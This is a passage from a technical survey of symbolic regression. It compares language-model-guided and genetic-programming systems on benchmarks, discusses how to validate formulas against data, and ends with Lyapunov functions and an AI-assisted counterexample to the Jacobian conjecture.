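| With an extra fit of the constants | 59.7% |
| With random corrections as well | 60.5% |
| With learned corrections instead of random ones | 63.6% |

The extra fit of the constants, which involves no learning, added 23 percentage points, far more than the learned corrections. This agrees with evidence that search programs often discard good skeletons because their constants are badly fitted. Part of the gain may also come from minimizing relative error at this stage, since that is what the test measures.

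Choosing formulas by low error can also lead the search toward the wrong form. For x up to 0.5, the formula x − x³/6 matches sin x to within 0.1%, but at x = 3 it gives −1.5 instead of 0.14. *L2G-SR* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a network to estimate, from the data and a candidate formula, how many edits separate the candidate's tree from the true one. The program picks formulas to revise by error in half of the rounds and by estimated distance in the other half.

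In one physics problem, the estimate led the program to a formula with over 20 times the error of the alternative, but the language model revised it into one that was almost exactly right. On 44 physics problems, the system solved 89.4% with the estimates and 74.2% when error alone guided the search. The estimates were rough, with a correlation of only 0.33 with the true distances on these problems. The best competing system in the same test solved 27.3%, so most of the system's advantage must come from its other parts, which include diagnostic tools for the language model, careful fitting and repeated simplification.

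### Should the language model write, judge or steer?

Each of these systems gives the language model a different role. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (Xie, Li and colleagues, July 2026) compares these roles directly. In the paper's own system, LLM-PySR, the language model chooses the variables, operators, transformations and maximum formula size. PySR then searches within those limits, fixed numerical rules determine which formulas to keep, and the language model uses the results to plan the next search.

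Two variants each change one step. In one, the language model writes the skeletons and a numerical routine only fits their constants. In the other, PySR still writes the formulas but the language model decides which to keep. Xie and colleagues also ran PySR alone and two existing systems, LLM-SR and DrSR, in which the language model writes the formulas. Every language model in the test was GPT-5.1. The test used 74 Feynman formulas with at most 500 training points each, and the table gives averages over the formulas.

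| Role of the language model | Predictions within 10% | Normalized error | Tokens per formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the limits of the search (LLM-PySR) | 95.8% | 0.034 | 91,000 |
| Judges PySR's formulas | 95.2% | 0.030 | 103,000 |
| Writes the skeletons | 89.2% | 0.387 | 450,000 |
| None (PySR alone) | 92.2% | 0.104 | 0 |
| Writes the formulas (LLM-SR) | 89.2% | 0.051 | 2,208,000 |
| Writes the formulas (DrSR) | 66.5% | 0.169 | 2,835,000 |

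The table only partly supports Xie and colleagues' conclusion that a language model should control the search and leave the choice of formulas to numerical rules. The controller and the judge perform almost equally well, with the judge slightly better on error. The table shows more clearly that PySR is better than the language model at writing formulas, and LLM-PySR used only about 4% as many tokens as LLM-SR. The language model's guidance added less than four percentage points over PySR alone. Some of that gain may come from recognizing famous formulas, because the model had access to the variables' meanings.

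Tests on seven harder formulas gave more evidence against the other roles. When the language model wrote the formulas, it did almost perfectly on familiar shapes, such as a standard oscillator, and very badly on unusual ones for bacterial growth and stress in materials. When it acted as a judge, it chose poorly for one of the oscillators. Seven cases are too few to show how common these failures are.

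Halving the number of permitted symbols makes a search for ten-symbol skeletons about a thousand (2¹⁰) times smaller. But if the language model leaves out an operator that the true formula needs, PySR cannot find that formula.

Xie and colleagues also applied LLM-PySR to real data on lithium-ion batteries, with 41 for the search, 43 for choosing among formulas and 40 for the final test. It predicted battery life N, in charging cycles, from one measurement:

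log₁₀ N = 3.208 − 9.535d + 4.475 |0.0411 − d|,

where d is the largest drop in the discharge curve between cycles 10 and 100. A battery with no drop should last about 2,500 cycles, and one with d = 0.0411 about 650. Beyond that point, further drops shorten the predicted life more slowly. The formula accounts for 83% of the variation in the test batteries, and a typical error is about 20% of the battery's life. People had prepared eleven candidate measurements in advance, and the data come from a 2019 study that GPT-5.1 may have known.

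### A language model trained for the task

Without special training, language models are poor at reading a formula off a list of numbers. Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolicLM*, started from Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model that got only 1.2% of their test formulas right to within a set tolerance. They generated 160,000 formulas with random physical quantities as variables, and discarded any that mixed units wrongly. The model first learned to write each formula from its data points, units and description. Reinforcement learning then used the reward

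R = R_parse × R_dim × (w₁R_sim + w₂R_equ + w₃R_num).

The first factor is 1 if the formula is readable, and the second is 1 if its units are consistent. Each is 0 otherwise, so a formula that fails either test scores 0. The terms in brackets measure how similar the skeleton is to the true one, whether it matches exactly, and how well the formula fits the data. On new data, the trained model revises its formulas over several rounds. In each round, it makes small changes to the best formula so far and combines parts of the five best into a new one.

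Imitation training raised the score on the paper's own test set from 1.2% to 43.8%, reinforcement learning raised it to 46.5%, and the rounds of revision raised it to 55.1%. PySR scored 50.6%. Training without the information about units and physical meaning lowered the score only from 43.8% to 43.0%.

On the 119 Feynman problems in SRBench, Yao and colleagues report an exact skeleton accuracy of 57.98%, meaning that 69 formulas had the right shape, though not necessarily the right constants. Their main comparison with other programs uses accuracy within a tolerance, where SymbolicLM scored 64.7% and PySR 63.9%, a difference of one problem. SymbolicLM had a clearer lead on 111 disguised versions of physics formulas, solving 46 while PySR solved 38. LLM-SR solved 37 of these, but with a limit of 32 formulas per problem, compared with 2,500 in the test by Xie and colleagues.

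SymbolicLM's results are impressive for a small model that could barely do the task before training. But the evidence that it beats genetic programming on standard physics formulas is weak.

### Where genetic programming still holds up

Li and colleagues' 129 problems give the broadest comparison, because nearly every kind of program has been tested on them. They took most of the scores from an earlier study. The last column comes from a stricter test with a single run per program, in which GPT-6 Astra judged whether some choice of constants would turn the program's formula into the true one.

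| Program | Within 1% | Within 0.1% | Right structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep symbolic regression | 0% | 0% | – |
| Kamienny and colleagues' transformer | 0.3% | 0% | – |
| Biggio and colleagues' transformer | 3.1% | 0.8% | – |
| uDSR | 29.5% | 12.4% | 0.8% |
| PySR | 29.5% | 14.5% | 4.7% |
| LaSR with GPT-OSS-120B | 16.0% | 10.1% | – |
| LLM-SR with GPT-OSS-120B | 28.2% | 11.4% | 4.7% |
| LLM-SR with Qwen3-Coder-480B | 41.1% | 18.1% | 5.4% |
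| SR-Scientist with GPT-OSS-120B | 63.6% | 49.4% | 7.0% |
| RISR with Qwen3-Coder-30B | 63.6% | 38.5% | 13.2% |

PySR did far better than the networks that work without evolution or a language model, and it beat LaSR no matter which of the tested language models LaSR used. It also beat LLM-SR when LLM-SR used GPT-OSS-120B or the 30-billion-weight Qwen3-Coder, but lost when LLM-SR used the 480-billion-weight Qwen3-Coder. It did much worse than SR-Scientist, an agent that writes code to examine the data and the errors of its formulas. PySR came closest to the language models in finding formulas with the right structure, which even the best system did for only 17 of the 129 problems.

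The transformers did much better on the Feynman formulas than on these problems, probably because the formulas and data here are less like the ones they trained on. Genetic search doesn't rely on training data, which is an advantage for a scientist with unfamiliar data. The advantage shrinks when the data have no known formula and methods are judged only by fit. On 57 such data sets in SRBench, the planning method of Shojaee and colleagues fitted better than the genetic programs, but its formulas averaged 96 nodes, too long for most people to interpret.

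## Checking a formula against data

The error a search program reports for a formula is measured on the data used in the search, so it is weak evidence that the formula is right. The program may have tried millions of formulas, and some of the best one's low error is luck. Better evidence comes from testing the formula on data not used in the search and on data outside the original range, adding noise to the data, repeating the search, comparing the result with a known formula and, best of all, running a new experiment.

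### Held-out data

The usual first step is to set aside part of the data before the search starts and use it only at the end, to measure the error. If someone tries ten formulas on this data and keeps the best, the data has become part of the search. This is why Xie and colleagues split their batteries into three groups, one for the search, one for choosing among formulas and one for the final test.

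Results also depend on how error is measured. Many benchmarks check whether every prediction is within some percentage of the true value, which is a harsh test when true values are close to zero. If the true value is 0.000001 and the prediction is 0.000002, the prediction is off by 100%. *FunctionEvolve* (Xia, Zhu and Yan, 2026) applied this test to the true formulas of 129 benchmark problems. Only 120 passed with a tolerance of 10%, and 102 with a tolerance of 1%. Some benchmarks ignore the worst 5% of points, and 122 of the true formulas then pass at 1%. A program's score should therefore be compared with the score of the true formulas.

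### Outside the training range

Held-out points usually come from the same range as the points used for fitting, so a good approximation passes a check on them as easily as the true formula. For example, x − x³/6 is close to sin x when x is small. Xia and colleagues found that many of the wrong formulas with very low errors resembled such approximations.

A formula's error can become enormous outside the range of the data used to fit it. Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, had GPT-4o-mini write and revise formulas for 24 biology problems from LLM-SRBench. The median normalized error was 0.001 on test data from the training range and 163 outside it. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1. In *SURFACEBENCH*, Kabra, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) fitted formulas for surfaces on coordinates between −5 and 5 and tested them between 5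 and 10 in both directions. Programs that did well inside the training range often did much worse outside it.

### Noise and repeated runs

If measurements have errors of about 1%, a formula that reproduces them to within 0.1% has fitted the errors as well as the law. Noise also makes rival formulas harder to tell apart. FunctionEvolve, the program of Xia and colleagues, uses a language model to edit formulas stored as trees. With exact data, its first choice had the right form for 72 of the 129 problems. This fell to 24 with 1% noise added to the data and to 13 with 5%. Kabra and colleagues tested programs on 13 surfaces with noise of 1%, 5% and 10%. The programs that use language models got much worse as the noise increased, while the others changed little, perhaps because their searches already limited their results more than the noise did. Anyone can run a similar test by adding realistic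 noise to their data and checking whether the search returns the same form.

Repeating the search with different random starting points shows how much the result depends on chance. In *SymbolicArena*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 15 programs three times on each of 50 problems. They scored each program from 0 to 100 on accuracy and on stability, which measures whether its runs produce valid and similar formulas. The most accurate program, iMCTS, scored 78 for accuracy but only 23 for stability. TPSR, the transformer that plans with tree search, scored 84 for stability but had the lowest accuracy, 28. It tended to make the same mistakes in every run.

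Rerunning a program can help show which parts of a formula to trust. Saveliev and colleagues ran theirs 25 times on simulated data from a lung tumor model whose equations they knew. The terms for the effects of chemotherapy and radiation on the tumor appeared in 24 and 25 runs, respectively. The growth term V ln V, where V is the tumor's volume, appeared in only 12. The other 13 runs approximated it with √V and ln V, and their errors were more than 20 times larger.

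### Deciding whether two formulas are the same

If the known answer is 2(x + 1), a program that returns 2x + 2 is correct because the two formulas are equivalent. Benchmarks with known answers therefore need a test for equivalence, as do scientists who suspect that a new formula is a known one written differently.

Symbolic regression programs usually return constants that are slightly off, such as 1.9998x when the law is 2x, so most benchmarks compare only the skeletons of the formulas, which leave the constants free. This makes "exact recovery" a looser standard than it sounds. For example, c₁x + c₂ sin x can represent the law 3x because c₂ can be zero, and several recent evaluations count such a formula as correct even if the fitted c₂ is not zero.

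One way to compare two formulas is to subtract one from the other and have an algebra program simplify the result. If it reaches 0 and every step was valid, the formulas are equal. Replacing √(x²) with x, for example, is valid only if x is never negative. If the program doesn't reach 0, the formulas may still be equal. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can always decide whether two formulas are equal if they can combine functions such as sine, the exponential and the absolute value.

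Another way to check whether two formulas are equal is to evaluate both at random points. A disagreement at a single point proves that they differ, unless rounding caused it. Agreement is only evidence, though it can be strong. Two different polynomials of degree 10 in one variable agree at no more than ten points, so a point chosen at random from a million will almost certainly reveal the difference. However, testing only positive points cannot distinguish x from |x|. Rounding can make equal formulas look different. For example, (1 − cos x)/x² equals 2 sin²(x/2)/x², but at x = 10⁻⁸ an ordinary computer gives 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, because it rounds cos x to 1.

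An equality graph stores groups of expressions that are known to be equal. Starting from 2(x + 1), a program applies rules such as a(b + c) = ab + ac and puts 2x + 2 in the same group. Every larger formula that contains one version then also contains the other. A formula with ten parts that have two versions each has 1,024 versions, but the graph stores only the 20 versions of the parts. The 2025 paper *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* describes how applying the rules repeatedly builds the groups. Two formulas are equal if the rules bring them into one group.

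Equality graphs also make searches more efficient. *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (de Franca and Kronberger, 2025) uses one to check whether a search has already tried a formula in another form. Such repeats are a common waste of effort in genetic programming. *EGG-SR* (2025) applies the same idea to tree search and reinforcement learning. The graph can fail to group two equal formulas if it lacks a rule or runs out of memory. A careless rule does more harm, because it can group formulas that aren't equal. For example, ln(x²) = 2 ln x holds for positive x, but for negative x the left side is defined and the right side is not.

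Many benchmarks now ask a language model to judge equivalence, because it can compare a formula with a piece of Python code. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 94.6% of 130 cases. Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 judge 500 cases. The models agreed on 476, and people settled the other 24. Some of the disagreements were about an oscillator whose velocity v can be negative, so vᶜ is not equivalent to |v|ᶜ. GPT-5.2 judged these correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 did not, though Claude was more accurate overall (98.6% against 96.4%).

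Even a small error rate in judging formulas matters when few of them are correct. PySR found the right structure for about 5% of the 129 problems, or six. A judge that wrongly accepted 5% of the incorrect formulas would add about six false successes.

### When the data cannot decide

A formula is identifiable if the data can distinguish it from its rivals. Suppose an experiment has two inputs, and the second is always twice the first, so x₂ = 2x₁. Then three different formulas give the same results:

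| x₁ | x₂ | 5x₁ | 3x₁ + x₂ | 2.5x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 12.5 |

In the first three rows, which are the experiment, x₂ is always twice x₁, so (5 − 2k)x₁ + kx₂ fits for every value of k. Adding a thousand more rows like these, or using perfect instruments, would not help. Preferring short formulas rules out 3x₁ + x₂ but does not decide between 5x₁ and 2.5x₂, which depend on different inputs. The last row does decide between them, because x₂ is not twice x₁ there.

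The tumor data of Saveliev and colleagues could not distinguish the true formula from two wrong ones. In the true model, a radiation dose d shrinks the tumor at a rate of 0.0398d + 0.00398d² per unit of volume. One run of their program found 0.04776d and later 0.02388d², and both versions fitted the data almost perfectly. These two expressions are equal only when d is 0 or 2, so every dose in the data must have been 0 or 2, where the true expression also has the same values. Saveliev and colleagues attribute the program's failure to find the d² term alongside the d term to its small coefficient, but no program could have told the two terms apart with these doses. Adding one simulated patient with a dose of 1 would have distinguished the three expressions, which give 0.04378, 0.04776 and 0.02388 at that dose.

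Before a search, it is worth plotting every input against every other to see whether any two move together. If two do, the remedy is to collect data in which they don't. When that is impossible, the search should be judged against a simpler formula than the original law. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), for example, scores programs against the form the true formula takes along the path the data follow.

### SRBench and LLM-SRBench

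SRBench, introduced in 2021, is the standard general benchmark for symbolic regression, with 252 problems by Zhang and colleagues' count. Some problems have known formulas, including those from Feynman's lectures and those for systems that change over time. Others are real data sets without a known formula, where the formula a method finds can be judged only by how well it predicts the data and how long it is. A revised version from 2025 has 24 problems and measures accuracy and complexity.

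Famous formulas make a poor test of language models, which may recognize the problem from the names of its variables. Shojaee and colleagues saw signs of this on the Feynman problems, where the error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts instead of falling gradually. FunctionEvolve's first choice was right for all 120 problems in a set of Feynman formulas and harder additions, but for many of them the language model had already proposed the correct formula before any search.

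To limit recall of known formulas in LLM-SRBench, Shojaee and colleagues created 111 transformed problems by solving Feynman's formulas for a different variable. For example, E = mv²/2 might become v = √(2E/m). They also discarded any transformed problem that a language model could solve without seeing data. *From Score to Diagnosis* (2026) cautions that the remaining problems may still be easier to recall than those in the benchmark's other part.

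The other part has 128 synthetic problems (129 in later papers) about chemical reactions, population growth, oscillators and the stretching of materials. Each formula combines standard terms with invented ones. For a reaction that uses up a substance of concentration A, a standard term is kA², and an invented one is kA²/(1 + βA⁴). GPT-4o proposed the terms and judged whether each combined formula was new. A numerical solver confirmed that the equations could be solved, and two experts checked that they were plausible.

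When the benchmark was released in 2025, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini had the best exact recovery rate on the transformed problems, 31.5%. Shojaee and colleagues also report 28.1% for the synthetic problems, but that figure matches one program's score on the 25 materials problems alone. Across all four subjects, the best program recovered about 17 of the 129 synthetic problems, or 13%.

A benchmark that prevents recall may still not measure scientific knowledge. The synthetic problems have new formulas, but these consist mostly of familiar parts. In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested a program on these problems that used no language model. It had a fixed list of 10 to 60 simple terms, depending on the number of variables, such as powers, sines, exponentials and products. It added one term at a time, for up to five rounds, and refitted all the constants after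 each addition. Its predictions were within 1% for 77.7% of the problems, compared with 63.6% for SR-Scientist, the best published result in their comparison. It found the right structure for 19.8%, compared with 7.8% for SR-Scientist. Adding terms suggested by a language model rarely solved more problems unless the researchers first cut the fixed list down to polynomials.

### FunctionEvolve's results

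FunctionEvolve has by far the highest published recovery rate on the synthetic problems. Xia and colleagues ranked its formulas by error on the training data and counted how often a correct formula ranked first and how often one was in the top 50. For comparison, they ran LLM-SR with the same language model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Subject | Problems | FunctionEvolve, top 50 | FunctionEvolve, first | LLM-SR, top 50 | LLM-SR, first |
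|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 36 | 31 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| Biology | 24 | 22 | 16 | 8 | 5 |
| Physics | 44 | 39 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Materials | 25 | 15 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 129 | 107 | 72 | 24 | 11 |

The headline figure of 107 problems solved (82.9%) counts a problem as solved if any of the program's 50 formulas is correct. A scientist with new data does not know the correct formula, so the 72 problems (55.8%) where the program's first choice was correct are closer to what it offers in practice. Considering size as well as error helps to narrow the choice. The five formulas with the best trade-off between the two included a correct one for 102 problems, compared with 89 for the five with the lowest error.

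The comparison with LLM-SR is less certain than the table suggests. Shojaee and colleagues reported about 17 correct first choices for LLM-SR with a much weaker language model, and Xia and colleagues suspect that the two groups judged answers differently. Still, the gap is far too large for this to explain. Without any language model, FunctionEvolve found 29 correct formulas in the top 50 and 16 as first choices, so its careful editing and fitting of constants account for some of its success.

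Its weak result on materials led Xia and colleagues to inspect the data. Each materials problem has two inputs, strain ε (how far the material has stretched) and temperature T. In all 25 problems, T equalled 273 + 500ε to within 0.00004 degrees. As in the x₂ = 2x₁ example, any term in T can therefore be rewritten as a term in ε with almost no change in the error. Eight of the formulas also contain a factor exp(−c/T) that barely varies. In one, it stayed between 0.978 and 0.989 throughout the training data, so a program could replace it with a constant. The right formula could hardly be distinguished from others using the data, and a correct answer on these problems probably depends partly on what the language model had already learned about materials.

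Newer papers report progress on other measures. *InsightSR* (2026) gets every prediction within 10% of the true value on 80.2% of the transformed problems, up from a previous best of 50.5%. This measures fit, and a formula can fit the data this closely without having the right form.

### Surfaces

In most benchmarks, a formula gives one number y as a function of some inputs, so its predictions are easy to compare with measurements. A sphere of radius R does not fit this pattern. It can be written as x² + y² + z² = R², as z = ±√(R² − x² − y²), or as three formulas that give x, y and z from two angles. The first version has no output to predict, and the second gives two values of z for most inputs. Doubling both sides of the first equation gives a different formula for the same sphere.

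Kabra and colleagues built SurfaceBench, a set of 183 surfaces written in these three ways, and compared the shapes themselves. Their program covers both surfaces with points and measures the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other surface. The Chamfer distance averages the squares of these distances, and the Hausdorff distance is the largest of them. If the correct surface is a sphere of radius 1 and a formula reproduces it exactly except for a thin spike of length 1 that holds 0.1% of the points, the Chamfer distance is at most about 0.001, but the Hausdorff distance is 1.

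Before measuring, the program shifts, rotates and rescales one surface to match the other, so that a harmless choice of coordinates doesn't count as an error. Rescaling also makes a sphere of radius 2 match a sphere of radius 1 perfectly, so a scientist who wants to know the radius needs another test.

The program OpenEvolve, run with GPT-4o-mini, found the right form for 50% of the surfaces given as z = f(x, y), and PySR did so for 25%. Yet PySR's surfaces were much closer to the true ones, with a Chamfer distance of 0.13 compared with 2.69 for OpenEvolve, because OpenEvolve often found the right kind of formula but fitted its constants badly. Under a stricter definition that allows only trivial differences in the written formula, programs with language models recovered 4% of all the surfaces, and programs without them recovered 6%. The language models in this test were small and are now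 old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

### Formulas from real data

Outside a benchmark nobody has the answer key, and people use the word "discovered" for quite different achievements.

In astronomy, symbolic regression has often rediscovered known laws. AI Feynman recovered the elliptical orbit of Mars from Kepler's tables, and the program of Cornelio and colleagues found a formula for pairs of orbiting stars that is almost exactly Kepler's third law with the masses included. In both cases, people could recognize the correct formula because they already knew the law. These results added nothing to astronomy, but they show that a search can work on real observations.

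In other cases the formula is new, but it is tested only on how well it predicts. The battery formula of Xie and colleagues is a useful predictor, though not a law of battery chemistry. *A-SR* (2026) uses a benchmark problem based on real tests in which engineers stretched samples of an aluminum alloy. Programs compete to predict the stress, so "discovery" there means finding a formula that closely fits the data.

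In the work of Saveliev and colleagues, a formula led to a laboratory experiment. RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, pauses many times along the way. Their data recorded these pauses at single-letter resolution in human cells, with up to 263 measurements for each site, including the nearby DNA sequence and chemical marks on the DNA and its packaging. A language model proposes terms for the formula, and linear regression finds their weights. The program then sets each weight to zero in turn and keeps the terms whose removal most increases the error on separate data.

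In the run that mattered, they asked what makes some pauses stronger than others and added data on DNA methylation, small chemical tags attached to the DNA. The program returned a sum of about a dozen terms. Two of them involve the methylation signal m:

0.0878m − 0.2199 ln(1 + m).

Saveliev and colleagues took this to mean that methylation within genes suppresses pausing. But the expression falls only until m reaches about 1.5 and then rises, so the sign of the effect depends on the values in the data. They therefore checked whether the two terms together correlated negatively with pausing. The correlation was negative in seven of ten runs on the original data, six of ten on an independent biological sample, and eight of ten when each run had only 100 randomly chosen measurements, so a single run could easily have missed the effect.

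Even a stable correlation leaves the problem of identifiability, because methylation occurs mainly where the letter C precedes a G and so correlates with the DNA sequence, which also affects pausing. An experiment can separate the two by changing the methylation and leaving the sequence alone. The researchers treated human colon cancer cells for three days with 5-azacytidine, a drug that reduces methylation, let them recover for two, and mapped the pauses again. The formula predicted more pausing, and the treated cells had more frequent and stronger pauses than untreated cells in both biological replicates, across about 3,000 sites in each condition (p = 4 × 10⁻⁵² for frequency and 3 × 10⁻³³ for strength).

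This is much better evidence than a low error, because the prediction came first and could have failed. But the tiny p-values come from counting thousands of sites, while the experiment had only two biological replicates. The drug is also toxic and becomes part of the cell's RNA, so it could affect pausing in other ways. Removing methylation by a different method would help to rule that out.

The experiment tested only the direction of one effect, and the rest of the formula remains an approximation. Neural networks predicted a benchmark version of the pausing data with about a third less error. Individual weights can also be misleading. The weight for nucleosomes, the spools that DNA winds around, was positive when the task was to tell pause sites from other sites but negative when the task was to predict the strength of pauses. "Discovered" here means that the formula led to a hypothesis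 about methylation that biologists had paid little attention to, and a first experiment supported it.

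## Formulas that can be proved correct

Measurements can rule out a formula, but they can't show that it holds everywhere. Some formulas, however, can be checked completely with mathematics. A neural network can then guess freely, because a proof shows that a formula is correct no matter how it was found.

### Lyapunov functions

A dynamical system is a set of rules for how quantities change over time. Take

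x′ = −x³ + y, y′ = −x − y³,

where x′ and y′ are the rates at which x and y change. At the origin both rates are zero, so nothing moves. This equilibrium is stable if a system that starts close enough to it stays close forever. Engineers need to know this about aircraft and power grids, and simulations can't settle it because they cover only the starting points that somebody tries.

Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to prove stability in 1892. An equilibrium is stable if some function V is zero there and positive everywhere else, grows without limit far away, and never increases as the system moves. V acts like the height of a ball rolling in a bowl. For the system above, V = x² + y² works. By the chain rule,

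V′ = 2x(−x³ + y) + 2y(−x − y³) = −2(x⁴ + y⁴),

which is negative everywhere except at the origin. V therefore keeps falling, and the system approaches the origin from every starting point.

Checking V took one line, but nobody knows a general method for finding it. If the rules are polynomials, programs such as SOSTOOLS can search for a V that is a sum of squares, though they struggle with more than a few variables. Some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial V at all. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved this in 2011 for x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y. The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² works for that system, because

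V′ = −(x² + 2y² + x²y² + (x − xy)²)/(1 + x²).

The numerator contains only squares, so V′ can't be positive. Writing an expression as a sum of squares certifies that it is never negative, and anyone can check the certificate by multiplying out the squares and comparing the result with the original expression.

### Training backwards from the answer

*Global Lyapunov functions* (Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, 2024) trained a transformer to produce a Lyapunov function V for a given system. Like the pretrained networks for symbolic regression, it needed a huge number of solved examples. Nobody can find a V for most random systems, so the team made the examples by choosing V first and then building a system to match.

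The example above can be built from V = x² + y², whose gradient, the direction in which V rises fastest, is (2x, 2y). Moving in the opposite direction, (−2x, −2y), makes V fall. Multiplying the two components by functions that are never negative, here x²/2 and y²/2, gives (−x³, −y³), and V still never rises. Adding (y, −x), a motion along the curves on which V is constant, gives the system x′ = −x³ + y, y′ = −x − y³, for which V is correct by construction.

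The program then simplifies the equations to hide how it made them. Without this step, a network might learn to read off the answer, as it would if it were trained to find the roots of polynomials already written as (X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 7).

After training on a million such polynomial systems, the network solved at least 99% of new ones from the same generator. For a harder test, Alfarano and colleagues drew random polynomial systems and kept those that an existing solver could handle. The network solved 73% of these, and 83% after they added 300 examples made with the solver to the training set.

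Alfarano and colleagues also tried random systems with no known solution, after removing the obviously unstable ones. The table gives the percentage solved. They wrote findlyap, a Python version of the SOSTOOLS search. LyZNet, which trains a neural network to act as the Lyapunov function V, was the best of the earlier neural methods.

| Random systems | Transformer | findlyap | LyZNet |
|---|---|---|---|
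| Polynomial, 2 or 3 equations | 11.8 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Polynomial, 2 to 5 equations | 10.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Non-polynomial, 2 or 3 equations | 12.7 | – | 3.5 |

Nobody knows how many of these systems are stable, so the best possible score may be far below 100%.

Twenty-five first-year master's students in mathematics each got three problems and 30 minutes, and together they solved 7 of the 75. The network solved 84% of the collection the problems came from. This comparison is weak because the participants were students rather than research mathematicians, and because the collection contained only systems that SOSTOOLS could already solve.

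A stable system has infinitely many Lyapunov functions, so an answer that differs from a stored one may still be correct. For polynomial systems, a solver looked for sums of squares that prove the Lyapunov conditions. For other systems, Alfarano and colleagues searched numerically for violations and also used dReal, a program that can prove inequalities over a region. Its proofs cover only a chosen ball around the origin, so the 12.7% score on these systems is weaker evidence of global stability than the polynomial scores. The tests can also reject correct functions, because they counted every timeout as a failure and dReal, given ten minutes, ran out of time on 17.4% of functions known to be correct.

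### A less flattering comparison

Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, reran the older methods on 600 systems from the same three families, with five minutes per system and the same check for every method. On the 400 polynomial systems, SOSTOOLS solved 174 and the 2024 transformer solved 81, the reverse of the earlier ranking. One reason is that the 2024 comparison used findlyap in place of SOSTOOLS, and findlyap solved only 92. The test also differed, since Fu and colleagues require V to work only on a bounded region.

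Their own system, SLyM, solved 218 of the polynomial systems and 326 of all 600. A small language model proposes the terms of V, such as x² and xy, and an optimization program finds their coefficients. Many symbolic regression programs separate skeletons from constants in the same way. When Fu and colleagues kept the terms proposed by the 2024 transformer but refitted their coefficients, the transformer's total rose from 141 to 263.

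SLyM can also find simpler functions than the published ones. For a standard example whose published V has eight terms, it found x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², which works on the same region. However, the common check accepts some functions after dense numerical sampling, so not all 326 come with a proof, and an engineer who plans to rely on one should ask for it.

*FISolver* (2026) applies backward generation to first integrals, quantities such as energy that stay constant as a system moves. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) instead searches expression trees with an optimization method meant to find the best formula overall. It criticizes the transformer approach for searching only locally.

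### The Jacobian conjecture

A counterexample can be even easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is about polynomial maps from n numbers to n numbers. The determinant of such a map's table of partial derivatives measures how the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be undone near every point. Keller asked whether a polynomial map with a nonzero constant determinant can always be undone everywhere by another polynomial map. For example, (x, y) → (x, y + x²) has determinant 1, and (x, y) → (x, y − x²) undoes it.

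On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample in three dimensions. It sends (x, y, z) to

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

This map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so nothing can undo it. The easiest is (0, 0, −1/4), where F₁ is just z. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, and so

F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
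F₂ = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Changing the signs of x and y reverses F₂ and F₃ and leaves F₁ alone, so (−1, 3/2, 13/2) goes to the same place.

The determinant takes more work, but a symmetry helps. Multiply x by a number k, divide y by k and divide z by k². This multiplies F₁, F₂ and F₃ by 1/k², 1/k and k. The input factors and the output factors both have the product 1/k², so the determinant does not change. Any point with x ≠ 0 can be moved to x = 1 in this way, so it is enough to calculate the determinant there. With u = 1 + y, the partial derivatives at x = 1 are as follows, with one row for each output and one column for each input:

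```
3yu²z + y³(6u+1)              3u²z + 2yu(3u+1) + y²(6u+1)    u³
3u²z + 6yuz + 3y²(3u+1) + 9y³  1 + 6uz + 6y(3u+1) + 9y²      3u²
2 − 6y − 3z                   −3                             −1
```

Adding one row or column to another, or a multiple of it, leaves a determinant unchanged. Add the second column to the first, then add u³ times the bottom row to the top row and 3u² times the bottom row to the middle row. Writing w for 3uz + 9u² − 15u + 2, this gives

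```
−u              uw + 1    0
−2              2w        0
−1 − 6y − 3z    −3        −1
```

The determinant is −1 × (−2uw + 2(uw + 1)) = −2 wherever x ≠ 0. Because the determinant is a polynomial, it must also equal −2 at x = 0.

Proof assistants confirmed the result within days. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the counterexample in Isabelle and extended it to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports Buzzard as saying that it had already passed in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning. The machine check is a convenience here, since anyone can do the calculation by hand in an hour. This was not true of the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean's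 kernel accepted the same month.

### Who found the counterexample

Ramos and colleagues report that Alpöge, in his announcement, thanks Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, for raising the question and credits Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 with work that led to the map. He does not explain there how he and the model divided the work. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who cautions that a one-line prompt would not have been enough. It also quotes Aaron Lou of OpenAI as saying that an internal version of the company's Codex had independently found essentially the same map.

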